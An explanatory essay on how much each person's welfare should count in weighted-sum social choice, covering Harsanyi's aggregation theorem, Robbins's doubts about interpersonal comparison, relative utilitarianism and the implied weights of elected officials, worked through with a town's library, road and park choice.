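# How much should each person's welfare count? Fair weights and the preferences of elected decision-makers

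## What does it mean to give a person's welfare a weight?

Most public decisions leave some people better off and others worse off. A common way to judge such decisions is to put a number on how each person fares under each option, add up the numbers, and rank the options by their totals. Whoever does this must decide how much each person counts. A weight sets this by multiplying a person's numbers before they are added to the total. This is part of social choice theory, which the philosopher Christian List defines in *Social Choice Theory* as the study of collective decision procedures.

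The total measures welfare, which can mean either how well a person's life goes or how far the person gets what he or she prefers. The two differ when people want things that are bad for them. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, allow that autonomous and fully informed people may prefer what is good for them, but they do not assume it. In the example that follows, welfare means the satisfaction of preferences, because the numbers come from preferences.

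### Utility numbers

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a person's preferred options get higher numbers. If the numbers had to match only the person's ranking, any numbers in the right order would do, so 100, 2 and 1 would work as well as 3, 2 and 1. To represent more than the ranking, theorists look at preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities.

Ann lives in a town that can afford to build only one of a library, a road or a park. She likes the library best and the park least, so we give the library a 1 and the park a 0. To find the road's number, we offer her a choice between the road for certain and a lottery that yields the library with probability p and the park otherwise. She takes the road when p is close to 0 and the lottery when p is close to 1. At some value of p in between, she does not mind which she gets, and that value becomes the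 road's number. For Ann it is 0.5.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that this procedure works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset if its probability is small enough. Mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries does not reverse their ranking. Such a person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities.

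The 1 and the 0 were a convention, though. If we multiply all of Ann's numbers by a positive constant and add any other constant, the new numbers describe the same preferences, because the expected utility of every lottery changes in the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related like this, since they differ in both the size of a degree and the location of zero. List compares scaling everyone's numbers up together to the difference between centimetres and inches. A change of scale preserves the ratios between one person's own steps. For Ann, going from the park to the road is exactly as big an improvement as going from the road to the library, whatever scale she uses. But her numbers contain no information about how big either step is compared with someone else's.

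### The town adds up

Ben, Ann's neighbour, wants the park and is indifferent between the library and the road. Cal also wants the park but would be nearly as happy with the library. He would give up a guaranteed library for a lottery between the park and the road only if the chance of the park were more than 95%.

| | Library | Road | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 |
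| Cal | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain sum | 1.95 | 0.5 | 2.00 |

A weighted sum ranks the options by W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where u₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is that person's weight, and so on for all n people. If every weight is 1, the park ranks higher, 2.00 to 1.95.

Ann's numbers can also be written as 10, 5 and 0, which represent the same preferences over the three projects and over every lottery between them. The totals then become 10.95 for the library, 5 for the road and 2.00 for the park, so the library wins. Multiplying her original numbers by anything above 1.05 would be enough to produce this result. Adding a constant to them would not change the ranking, since it raises all three totals equally. For a fixed group of people, then, the ranking by weighted sum depends on the arbitrary unit but not on the arbitrary zero.

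The choice of scale can change the result even when a vote is less close than the one in this small town. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, give an example with two populations of equal size choosing between options a and b, where b has utility 0 for everyone. In the first population, option a has utility 1 for 90% of people and −1 for the rest. In the second, it has utility 1 for 30% and −1 for 70%. Adding the two populations' averages gives option a a score of 0.4, so it wins. If the second population's numbers are tripled, the score becomes −0.4 and b wins. Tripling the numbers doesn't change anyone's choices, so no data on choices could show which set of numbers is correct. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey conclude that the scale is "entirely at the discretion of the social planner or analyst". Putting everyone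 on a range from 0 to 1, as the table above does, is also a discretionary choice and needs its own defence.

Some comparisons do not depend on the scale at all. The Pareto condition requires that if everyone finds one option at least as good as another, and someone finds it better, the group's ranking puts it higher. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls a version of this principle, stated for uncertain prospects, an expression of ethical individualism, because it makes the moral evaluation depend on the evaluations of individuals and on nothing above them. In the town, Ann and Cal prefer the library to the road and Ben does not mind, so the library must rank above the road. Every weighted sum with positive weights agrees, however anyone stretches the scales. (A weaker form of the condition, which Blackorby and Bossert also define, applies only when every single person gains.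 Ben's indifference would be enough to keep it from applying here.)

### Two jobs in one number

A person's weight in a weighted sum of utilities is the product of two factors that are easy to confuse. The first is a conversion rate, which turns that person's arbitrary units of utility into units of welfare that mean the same for everybody. The second is importance, which is how much a unit of welfare counts when it goes to this person rather than to another. An executor who divides an estate among heirs in several countries likewise needs both exchange rates and each heir's share, and the exchange rates don't determine the shares. If k is Ann's conversion rate and m is her importance, her weight is w = k × m.

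Suppose the mayor prefers the library to the park, and is indifferent between the park for certain and a lottery with about a 51% chance of the library and a 49% chance of the road. If Ben and Cal each have a weight of 1 in the table's units, these preferences fit a weight of 2 for Ann. This might be favouritism. Perhaps Ann and Ben have equally much at stake and the mayor, an old friend of Ann's, counts her double (k = 1, m = 2). But perhaps Ann has twice as much at stake as Ben, and the mayor counts the two of them equally (k = 2, m = 1). Or perhaps Ann has four times as much at stake and the mayor counts her at half (k = 4, m = 0.5), which would be unfair to Ann. The mayor would make the same choices in all three cases, whatever the options and even when they are gambles, so we can infer only the product of k and m from the mayor's choices.

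Amartya Sen raised this objection to attempts to base utilitarianism on preferences over lotteries. As *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) reports it, the weights cannot be determined independently of the utility functions they multiply. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepts this for weighted sums but shows that the problem is peculiar to them. Consider a decision-maker who scores each option partly by the average utility and partly by the utility of whoever is worst off. When the options vary enough that a different person becomes the worst off, the decision-maker's trade-offs change abruptly. An observer who finds this change has found where the decision-maker regards the two people as equally badly off. Mononen proves that for a broad family of such rules the choices determine both the weights and the common scale, and that identification fails only when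 the rule has no concern for the worst off and is a pure average.

The result is useful, but it reveals only the decision-maker's opinion about how Ann's position compares with Ben's, not whether that opinion is right. Economists have argued for about a century over whether such an opinion can be right or wrong at all.

### Robbins's objection

The classic statement of the doubt comes from the economist Lionel Robbins (1932), who criticized an argument for redistribution that most English economists of the time took for granted. The argument's premise is that the more a person has of anything, the less that person values a bit more of it. Its proponents concluded that a rich man values an extra pound less than a poor man does, so moving pounds from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, provided production does not suffer. Robbins accepted the premise as a claim about one person but thought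 it was a mistake to use it to compare two people.

Robbins contrasted two disagreements. If you and I dispute whether A prefers n to m, we can ask A, or offer A both and watch which one A chooses. If we dispute whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, we have no way to settle it. A and B may each insist on having the greater satisfaction. A blood test would measure their blood, not their satisfaction, and neither can learn what goes on in the other's mind by introspection. Robbins then imagined a visitor from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. Robbins wrote that we might find the claim hateful but could not refute it. The visitor rescales his caste's satisfaction, as Ann's was rescaled earlier, but he presents the factor of ten as a fact.

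Robbins concluded that comparisons between people are "essentially normative", a narrower conclusion than its reputation suggests. He thought it convenient to assume that people in similar circumstances are capable of equal satisfaction, and he firmly believed that modern societies built on any other assumption are unstable, but he objected to presenting the assumption as science. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment reprinted in 1997, he described the practical implications of the disagreement as "very slender". An article in Mises Wire points out that in the same comment Robbins did not dismiss comparisons as meaningless, and that he called himself a provisional utilitarian. Kenneth Arrow went further in 1951 and held that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts that economists have stayed divided since, with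 John Harsanyi the best-known defender of comparison.

One reply is that Robbins's standard was too strict. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* makes a common-sense case of this kind against the view that every mind is inscrutable to every other. A nurse who sends a patient with a crushed hand in ahead of one with a splinter is comparing two people's suffering, and few would say she has merely expressed a value. The reply is fair for extreme cases, but it gives little help with Ann and Ben, who differ by an amount no onlooker could judge.

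The strength of the objection also depends on what welfare is. List notes that the objection is strongest if welfare is a feeling that only the person who has it can observe. If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, one could anchor each person's scale at their most and least preferred outcomes, but people who have expensive tastes or have learned to want little make this method problematic. Comparisons of resources are easier to check, but they measure something other than what people feel or want.

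Luce and Raiffa complained in 1957 that no "outside thing" exists against which to measure two people's utilities. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to supply one. They start from the special case in which each person's utility equals the amount of some good x that he or she has, plus a personal term for everything else. Then t more units of x raise anyone's utility by exactly t, so x serves as a common unit. Caradonna and Raines extend the idea from ordinary goods to abstract ones. Any family of changes to the state of society will do, as long as a change of size t raises each person's utility by t from every starting point. They do not claim that utilities in a common unit reflect what people actually feel. Often several common units are available, and the sums they produce can rank the same policies differently, so someone has to pick the unit on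 other grounds. The method narrows the choice a good deal, but it still leaves a role for the outside normative judgment that, according to Caradonna and Raines, is broadly agreed to be necessary for comparisons between people.

### The cost of refusing to compare

A cautious town council might therefore decline to compare its residents and act only where the Pareto condition ranks the options. It would choose the library over the road, but it could not choose between the library and the park, because one choice would hurt Ann and the other would hurt Ben. Nearly every real policy also hurts somebody, whether it is a tax, a bypass or a change in school catchment areas.

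Blackorby and Bossert present a result, going back to Arrow and Sen, about rules that rank the remaining options without comparing people's welfare. Suppose the ranking depends only on the utility numbers, places one option above another whenever everyone is better off under it, does not jump when the numbers change slightly, and stays the same when anyone's utility scale is stretched or shifted. The only rules that meet these conditions rank the options by a single person's preferences, whatever the others want.

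Suppose there are only two people, and Ann prefers one option while Ben prefers the other. Stretching and shifting each person's scale separately can turn the numbers in this dispute into those of any other dispute between them. The ranking must stay the same when the scales change in this way, so whoever wins one dispute wins them all. The council can't avoid this by calling every dispute a tie, because two options could then each tie with a third even though both people prefer one of the two to the other. If the council must also treat residents alike whatever their names, no rule meets all the requirements.

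A weighted sum avoids this problem by allowing some comparison of people's welfare. In List's terms, it requires comparable units, so that the council can compare Ann's gain with Ben's loss. It does not require comparable levels, so the council need not know which of the two is better off to begin with. The council would need to know that to apply a rule that favours the worst-off person.

### The official's ranking

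The town's mayor has to choose, and elected officials usually rank options without writing down a utility number for anyone. An observer can still ask which weights would make the mayor's choices the best ones under a weighted sum of people's welfare. These are the mayor's implied weights, and Harsanyi proved a theorem about when such weights must exist. A fair weighting is one that a principle of impartiality would support, regardless of who holds office. Voters, donors, party and conscience all shape the mayor's implied weights, and nothing in the definitions requires those weights to be fair. How does an elected official's ranking relate to a fairly weighted sum of the welfare of the people it affects, and which should govern the decision when the two differ?

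## Must a consistent decision-maker be maximising a weighted sum?

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a decision-maker who meets three conditions must rank options in the same order as some weighted sum of people's utilities, even if they have never thought about weights. His aggregation theorem concerns a group of people and one observer who ranks options on the group's behalf. Economists usually call this ranking the "social preference", but it belongs to the observer, not to society as a whole, and the observer can be a philosopher, a planner or a mayor.

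### Harsanyi's theorem

Let p and q stand for lotteries over outcomes. We write p ≿ᵢ q if person i finds p at least as good as q, p ≻ᵢ q if i finds p better, and p ∼ᵢ q if i finds them equally good. The same signs without a subscript describe the observer's ranking. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking ≿ᵢ meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so person i has a utility function uᵢ.
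2. The observer's ranking ≿ meets the same four conditions, so the observer also has a utility function, W.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. In symbols, if p ∼ᵢ q for every i, then p ∼ q. Economists call this Pareto Indifference.

It follows that W = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + b for some numbers w₁ to wₙ and b. The constant b does not affect the ranking.

Nothing so far prevents a weight from being zero or negative. Pivato gives conditions that do this in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the observer finds p at least as good as q whenever everyone in the group does, the weights can all be zero or more. If the observer also meets Strong Pareto, the weights can all be positive. Strong Pareto applies the Pareto condition to lotteries, requiring that p ≻ q whenever p ≿ᵢ q for everyone and p ≻ᵢ q for at least one person.

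The weights are unique only if people's interests can vary separately. The Independent Prospects condition requires that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. When it holds, the weights are unique apart from a common factor that multiplies them all. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give an example where it fails. A third person's utility always equals 2u₁ + 2u₂, so weights of 1, 1 and 0.5 produce the same totals as weights of 4, 4 and −1. We could therefore describe the same observer as caring about the third person or as wishing that person harm.

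### Two people and a coin

We can prove this for two people using little more than coin tosses. Ann would like a garden plot from the council, Ben would like a parking space, and neither cares what the other gets. We set each person's utility to 0 for getting nothing and 1 for the best thing the council could offer. Ann's utility from the plot is a, and Ben's from the parking space is b. W(a, b) is the observer's utility when both get their wish, and W(a, 0) is the observer's utility when only Ann does. We set W(0, 0) to 0.

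The council could toss a coin to decide whether both of them get their wish or neither does. Or it could toss a coin to decide which one of them does. Ann has a 50% chance of the plot either way, and Ben has a 50% chance of the parking space, so each is indifferent between the two procedures. By Pareto Indifference the observer must be indifferent too, which means that

½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b).

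Since W(0, 0) is 0, W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

Ann is indifferent between getting the plot for certain and getting the best thing on offer with probability a and nothing otherwise, because that is how we defined a, her utility from the plot. Ben gets nothing in either case, so the observer is also indifferent, and W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning for Ben gives W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1). If we write w₁ for W(1, 0) and w₂ for W(0, 1), then W(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b.

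This proof follows the one in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), which uses apples and strawberries. The adding comes from the arithmetic of probabilities and from Pareto Indifference, while the weights come from the observer, since w₁ is the value the observer puts on Ann having the best and Ben having nothing. The proof also assumes that Ann's plot and Ben's parking space can occur in any combination. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, Harsanyi relied on this assumption from the start but stated it only in 1992. Other proofs avoid it, but they use harder mathematics and their weights may not be unique.

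### Mayor Ann

Suppose the town that must choose between a library, a road and a park elects Ann mayor. Everyone's utilities are as in the earlier table, but Ann gives herself a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. The library scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.79 and the park scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40, so she builds the library. With equal weights, the park won.

If a leader meets Harsanyi's assumptions, her ranking can differ from a fairly weighted sum only in its weights. Critics who think she has neglected the town's welfare are therefore objecting to the rate at which she trades one resident's utility for another's. That rate combines a conversion of units with a judgment of importance, so the 0.6 alone doesn't prove favouritism.

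Ann's weight of 0.6 would also be hard to discover. Suppose we know how she ranks the three projects and every lottery between them. Her weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give totals of 0.79 for the library, 0.30 for the road and 0.40 for the park. Weights of 0.41, 0.005 and 0.30 give 0.695, 0.205 and 0.305. Each total is lower by 0.095, so both sets of weights give the same ranking of all the lotteries, even though Ben hardly counts in the second set. Three projects are too few to satisfy Independent Prospects for three people. To find out how much Ben counts, we would need to see what risk to the other residents' projects Ann would accept to fix something that matters only to him, such as a blocked drain outside his house. Economists who infer weights from political parties' tax plans also need informative choices.

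Some leaders don't fit the theorem. Suppose two budgets are equally good for every resident, but the mayor prefers one because it pays for a taller monument. No set of weights can produce this preference, since equal utilities always give equal totals. But if the mayor counts as a resident and enjoys monuments, the preference is part of her own utility and the theorem applies again. The theorem also covers selfish and spiteful mayors, who violate Strong Pareto but satisfy Pareto Indifference. A mayor who follows only her own preferences has weights of 1, 0 and 0, and one who wants Ben to suffer gives him a negative weight.

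The theorem also doesn't apply to leaders whose preferences are inconsistent. If a third of a town ranks three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, a mayor who sides with the majority on every pair prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A mayor who follows the latest poll may imply different weights with each decision, so that no single set fits them all. A coalition cabinet whose ministers trade votes may not have a ranking at all.

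The 1955 theorem takes people's utility functions as given, so a mayor who stays in office for long could satisfy it with one set of weights now and a different set once Ben takes up reading. Sen thought that this dependence of the weights on people's utility functions disqualified the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* answers his objection by requiring the observer to rank the options under every possible set of utility functions, and to compare two options using only the utilities people get from those two. Given Harsanyi's other conditions, the same weights must then apply whatever people come to want, though they don't have to be equal.

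### Are the utilities welfare?

Harsanyi believed his theorem provided a foundation for utilitarianism, by which he meant ranking options by people's total welfare. Sen replied that the theorem yields "only linearity". Its utilities are numbers that fit people's choices between lotteries. A person's welfare might be a different quantity that ranks outcomes in the same order but spaces them differently.

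For example, suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. One option gives Ann and Ben 5 units of welfare each, and another gives one of them 10 and the other none. Total welfare is the same, but total utility is 4.47 in the first case and 3.16 in the second. An observer who adds up utilities therefore prefers the equal split, and in terms of welfare is a prioritarian, someone who gives extra value to gains for the badly off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but still find the theorem valuable. The same square root makes it better for a person to have a moderate amount of welfare for certain than to gamble it on double or nothing. So under Harsanyi's assumptions, anyone who gives priority to the badly off must also think it is good for a person to be cautious about their own welfare.

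Weymark added that even the linear form depends on which numbers we use to represent utility. If we square everyone's utilities, the new numbers still rank all outcomes in the same order, but the observer's total becomes a sum of the new numbers' square roots. We lose the convenient link to expected values, and Weymark saw no reason beyond convenience to insist on it.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer both objections by starting with an old-school utilitarian, who already has a measure of each person's welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by adding it up. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. If utility is the square root of welfare, as in the example, a contradiction follows. The old-school utilitarian thinks that 4 units for Ann and none for Ben are exactly as good as 2 units each. But under Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must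 add utilities, which come to 2 in the first case and 2.83 in the second, and no weights can remove the mismatch for all such pairs. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that only a straight-line relation between utility and welfare avoids the contradiction. Every other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then be ranking options by a weighted sum of welfare. They concede that the weights may be unequal, which they call a weakness from a utilitarian's perspective.

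Greaves offers a different defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She calls the objection a "semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that words like "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity before decision theory existed, so Harsanyi was free to make them precise using lotteries. Her defence covers the spacing of one person's numbers, but she agrees with the critics about the weights and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

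The philosopher John Broome tried to derive comparisons between people from ethical judgment. On his view, when we correctly judge that a benefit to Ann counts for more than a benefit to Ben, we also determine that Ann's benefit is bigger. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not find their proposal normatively compelling. Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, denies that the theorem either depends on comparisons or delivers them. A courier can charge for a parcel at one rate per centimetre and another per kilogram without assuming that a kilogram is a bigger quantity than a centimetre. An observer's weights can likewise be rates at which each person's utility contributes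 to the observer's own ranking.

Nebel's reading seems safer for politicians. If a mayor's judgments determined the size of people's benefits, Mayor Ann's 0.6 would mean that she has more at stake than her neighbours, and favouritism would be impossible by definition. Broome's view avoids this only because it concerns correct ethical judgments, and the mayor's choices can't show whether hers are correct.

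### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, first published in 1953. In it, an observer has to choose for the town without knowing which resident he or she will be, but with an equal chance of being each of them. An observer who became Ben would have Ben's tastes as well as his circumstances. Harsanyi held that an impartial moral judgment is what a rational observer would prefer in this position.

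With n people, the observer has a 1/n chance of being each of them. If the observer maximises expected utility, the value of an option is (1/n)(U₁ + … + Uₙ), where U₁ is the observer's utility from living as the first person under that option. Everyone has the same weight because everyone has the same probability. In the town, if we use the scales as given, the library is worth 0.65 and the park 0.67, so the observer prefers the park.

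But the observer also has to put the residents' lives on one scale, and the equal chances can't do this. Suppose the observer thinks that getting the library instead of the park would matter twice as much in Ann's life as the opposite change would in Ben's. Then the library is worth (2 + 0 + 0.95)/3, or 0.98, and wins easily. In the terms used earlier, the equal chances fix each person's importance but leave the conversion rates open. Two observers who are equally impartial can disagree about what it is like to be Ann, and they will then rank the projects differently. (Relative utilitarianism, which puts each person's best and worst options at 1 and 0, is an attempt to fix the rates from preferences alone.)

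The argument also works only if someone in this position would maximise expected utility. John Rawls, who used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice*, held that such a person would make the worst position as good as possible. One can also doubt that morality is about what a self-interested person, however rational, would want without knowing their position.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also describe a more direct argument for equal weights. They add to the theorem a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Ann at level x and Ben at level y must then be as good as Ann at y and Ben at x. In a sum, a move from y to x must therefore add the same amount whether Ann or Ben makes it. Mayor Ann, whose choices favour herself on the table's scales, would violate this principle if those scales measured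 welfare in common units. The argument doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else, but someone must still judge when Ann and Ben are equally well off. Robbins doubted that we could do this without a value judgment, and neither of Harsanyi's arguments removes that doubt.

### Fair draws and unequal outcomes

The economist Peter Diamond (1967) attacked the assumption that the observer should maximise expected utility. Suppose the council has one garden plot, which Ann and Ben want equally. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben. Harsanyi's assumptions imply that tossing a coin for it is exactly as good as simply giving it to either of them, because the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both a fair chance. Many people would agree, and public bodies hold draws for school places and housing.

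Defenders of the theorem can reply that Ann getting the plot because the mayor picked her is a different outcome from Ann winning it in a draw. If residents resent being passed over without a draw, their utilities already include the difference. This saves the theorem, but with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, almost any pattern of choices counts as consistent. Diamond's side also faces a practical puzzle. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, the mayor again has to choose between giving her the plot and tossing a coin. If a coin toss is always better, the mayor will never hand over the plot. To avoid this, the mayor has to let the earlier draw count, so what she values cannot depend only on the chances that remain.

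Because of Diamond's example, Mononen relaxes Harsanyi's conditions, but only for choices that involve trade-offs between people. The observer has a range of weights rather than a single set, and scores each option with the weights in the range that are least favourable to it. Suppose Ann's weight can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and Ben's is 1 minus Ann's. Giving Ann the plot scores 0.3, because that is her lowest possible weight. Giving it to Ben also scores 0.3, for the same reason. A coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, which scores 0.5 whatever the weights, so the observer prefers the coin toss.

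Mononen's result applies to observers of this kind. It shows that their choices can reveal weights and a common scale, which choices based on a plain sum cannot. The result requires that any shift of utility from one person to another changes the score in some situation. A plain sum doesn't meet this condition, because a shift at exactly the rate of exchange between two people never changes the total. So the choices of a mayor who sometimes prefers a fair draw reveal more about how she compares residents than the choices of a mayor who never does.

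People who care about equality object to the Pareto condition instead. In the proof above, one coin toss gave either both Ann and Ben their wish or neither, and the other always left one of them disappointed. An egalitarian could prefer the first because it never produces an inequality. Pareto Indifference forbids this preference, since each person's own chances are the same under both tosses. Greaves counts the belief that equality of welfare matters in itself as a principled reason to reject the condition for lotteries. Someone who rejects it there can still accept it for outcomes that are certain. A mayor with this belief may be consistent and kind to everyone, and still have no implied weights in Harsanyi's sense.

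### When people disagree about the facts

So far, everyone has agreed on the probabilities, as they would about a coin, but voters usually disagree about what a policy will do. Suppose a company offers to redevelop the old market. If the new market draws crowds, Ann gains 1 unit of utility and Ben loses 1. If it stays quiet, Ann loses 1 and Ben gains 1. Either way, the building work will lower each person's utility by 0.1. Ann is 80% sure of crowds and Ben is 80% sure of quiet, so each expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, and both want the project. But the equally weighted sum of their gains and losses is −0.2 whether or not the crowds arrive, so a mayor who gives them equal weight knows that the project is a mistake, whatever she believes about the crowds.

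The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the conflict is general. Suppose each person maximises expected utility using their own probabilities, and people's tastes and beliefs vary enough. Then an observer who also maximises expected utility, with one set of probabilities, can respect every unanimous preference only by following a single person, and Strong Pareto rules out even that. The observer can still add up people's utilities if they all have the same beliefs, or average their beliefs if they all have the same tastes.

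One response is to give up the Pareto condition where the agreement rests on conflicting beliefs.

Greaves reports that Mongin and the economist Claude d'Aspremont defend this by arguing that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their beliefs about the facts do not deserve the same deference. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed that if the Pareto condition applies only where people agree on the relevant probabilities, the observer can again use a weighted sum of utilities, together with a weighted average of beliefs. A mayor who turns down a project that everybody wants may therefore still give everyone positive weight. We also can't work out a leader's weights from her risky decisions without knowing what she expected to happen.

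Andrew Critch, later with Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), kept the Pareto condition but gave up fixed weights. They considered two parties with different beliefs who must agree in advance on a policy for a machine that will act for both over time. The parties want a policy to which no alternative is preferred by both, each judging by their own beliefs. Such a policy maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, each calculated with that party's own probabilities. After the machine observes something, each party's weight in later decisions is their original weight multiplied by the probability they had given to that observation.

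Suppose Ann and Ben start with weights of 0.5 each and the redeveloped market draws crowds. Ann had given this a probability of 0.8 and Ben 0.2, so their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Ann's welfare now counts four times as much as Ben's, and after another success of the same kind it would count sixteen times as much. In effect, they have bet influence on their forecasts, and both were glad to do so because each expected to be right. An impartial observer would hardly think that Ben's welfare matters less because he misjudged a market, and Ben now has good reason to want new weights. A machine with a fixed policy would keep using the old ones, but Ben can vote against a mayor who tries to do the same.

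## Can fair weights be computed from people's own preferences?

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights to the observer, but a simple rule would set them without the observer's judgment. The rule gives each person a utility of 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best, then adds these utilities with a weight of 1 for everyone. Economists call this relative utilitarianism, because it measures what people gain relative to the most they could gain. The table for Ann, Ben and Cal already used this scale, and the park had a higher total than the library, 2.00 to 1.95.

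To put any set of numbers on this scale, we subtract the person's lowest utility and divide by the range, the highest minus the lowest. If Ann's numbers are 10, 5 and 0 instead of 1, 0.5 and 0, dividing by 10 makes them the same. So the totals no longer depend on the arbitrary unit, and anyone who knows people's preferences over lotteries can calculate them. Removing the unit doesn't make the rule fair, though, and its defenders have looked for principles that lead to it.

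### A plot for Ann and a drain for Ben

In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) derive the rule by adding one principle to Harsanyi's conditions. They begin with two-person situations, in which one person prefers lottery p to lottery q, another prefers q to p, and everyone else is indifferent. Fairness is easier to judge in these cases than when a whole town disagrees.

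Suppose the council could also give Ann a garden plot or unblock the drain outside Ben's house, and nobody else minds either way. For any prospect p, let Φ(p) be Ann's utility on the 0–1 scale, measured with the same kind of lottery as the road. Karni and Weymark define her strength of preference for p over q as Φ(p) − Φ(q). This is a difference between two probabilities, so we can think of it as how much probability of her favourite outcome she would give up to have p instead of q. Say that Ann would give up a 0.2 chance of her favourite outcome for the plot, and Ben would give up a 0.05 chance of his for a working drain.

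Now let p be a 10% chance of the plot and q a 40% chance that the council fixes the drain. Ann prefers p with a strength of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Ben prefers q with a strength of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Because the two strengths are equal, Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom requires the observer to be indifferent between p and q.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of everyone's Φ. Choosing p over q adds 0.02w₁ to this sum through Ann's utility and subtracts 0.02w₂ through Ben's, and nobody else's utility changes. Since the observer is indifferent, 0.02w₁ − 0.02w₂ = 0, so w₁ = w₂. The Independent Prospects condition guarantees that everyone has something like the plot or the drain that matters only to them, and we can always adjust the chances until two people's preferences are equally strong. The argument therefore works for every pair of people, so all the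 weights are equal.

We make the moral judgment before doing any algebra, when we treat Ann's 0.02 and Ben's 0.02 as equal stakes. The lotteries show that each of them would give up the same chance of their own best outcome, but not that the gap between best and worst is as big in Ann's life as in Ben's. Karni and Weymark call their use of these strengths of preference to compare people a "normative judgment", and they accept that, like Robbins's working assumption, it treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. The 0–1 scale sets the conversion rates, and the impartiality axiom then makes everyone equally important.

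Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi's choice of utility numbers applies here too, since a difference in probabilities is not the only measure of strength of preference. Karni and Weymark give several reasons for using it, including that it is natural and keeps the sums simple, but they concede that all these reasons are contentious.

### One person gets everything

*Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal 2000) arrives at similar weights by considering how to divide goods. Segal's 1996 working paper defines a social policy as a rule for dividing whatever stock of goods a society turns out to have. A policy that always gives everything to one person, such as Ann or Ben, is a dictatorship, and Segal's key axiom is that people agree that all dictatorships are equally bad.

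To see how this fixes the weights, suppose having nothing gives each person a utility of 0, and having everything would give Ann 50 and Ben 10. The weighted total is 50 × w₁ if Ann gets everything and 10 × w₂ if Ben does. The two policies are equally bad only if these totals are equal, so Ben's weight must be five times Ann's. In general, each person's weight is 1 divided by the greatest utility they could get. If we double all of Ann's numbers, her weight halves and the ranking of policies stays the same.

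The axiom is attractive because people can accept it without discussing utility. Residents who disagree about whether Ann or Ben enjoys things more may readily agree that neither should own the whole town. But Segal needs them to agree that the two dictatorships are exactly as bad as each other. Someone might reasonably think both are appalling, but Ann's slightly less so because she would get a great deal out of it. Rejecting that view requires much the same moral judgment that Karni and Weymark make. The argument also fits dividing inheritances and budgets better than choosing public projects such as parks. If Ann could dictate the town's choice of project, she would pick the library, which would please Cal nearly as much as her.

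Other derivations start from general conditions on how an observer should respond to people's preferences. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all the conditions in his impossibility theorem. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened those conditions and proved that exactly one rule meets the weaker versions. That rule scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, then adds them across people.

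Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, found a simpler proof. They study the rate at which an observer trades one person's chance of their best outcome against another person's, and restrict how this rate may depend on people's preferences. The rate between Ann and Ben can depend only on what those two want, so Ben can't get extra weight because his tastes are unusual in the town. The rate also can't change when Ben changes his mind about a redundant option, one that everybody finds exactly as good as some lottery over the others. Together with the first condition, this stops an observer from giving less weight to people with supposedly bad taste. Finally, the rate can't depend on people's names. Only equal weights on 0–1 scales satisfy all these conditions.

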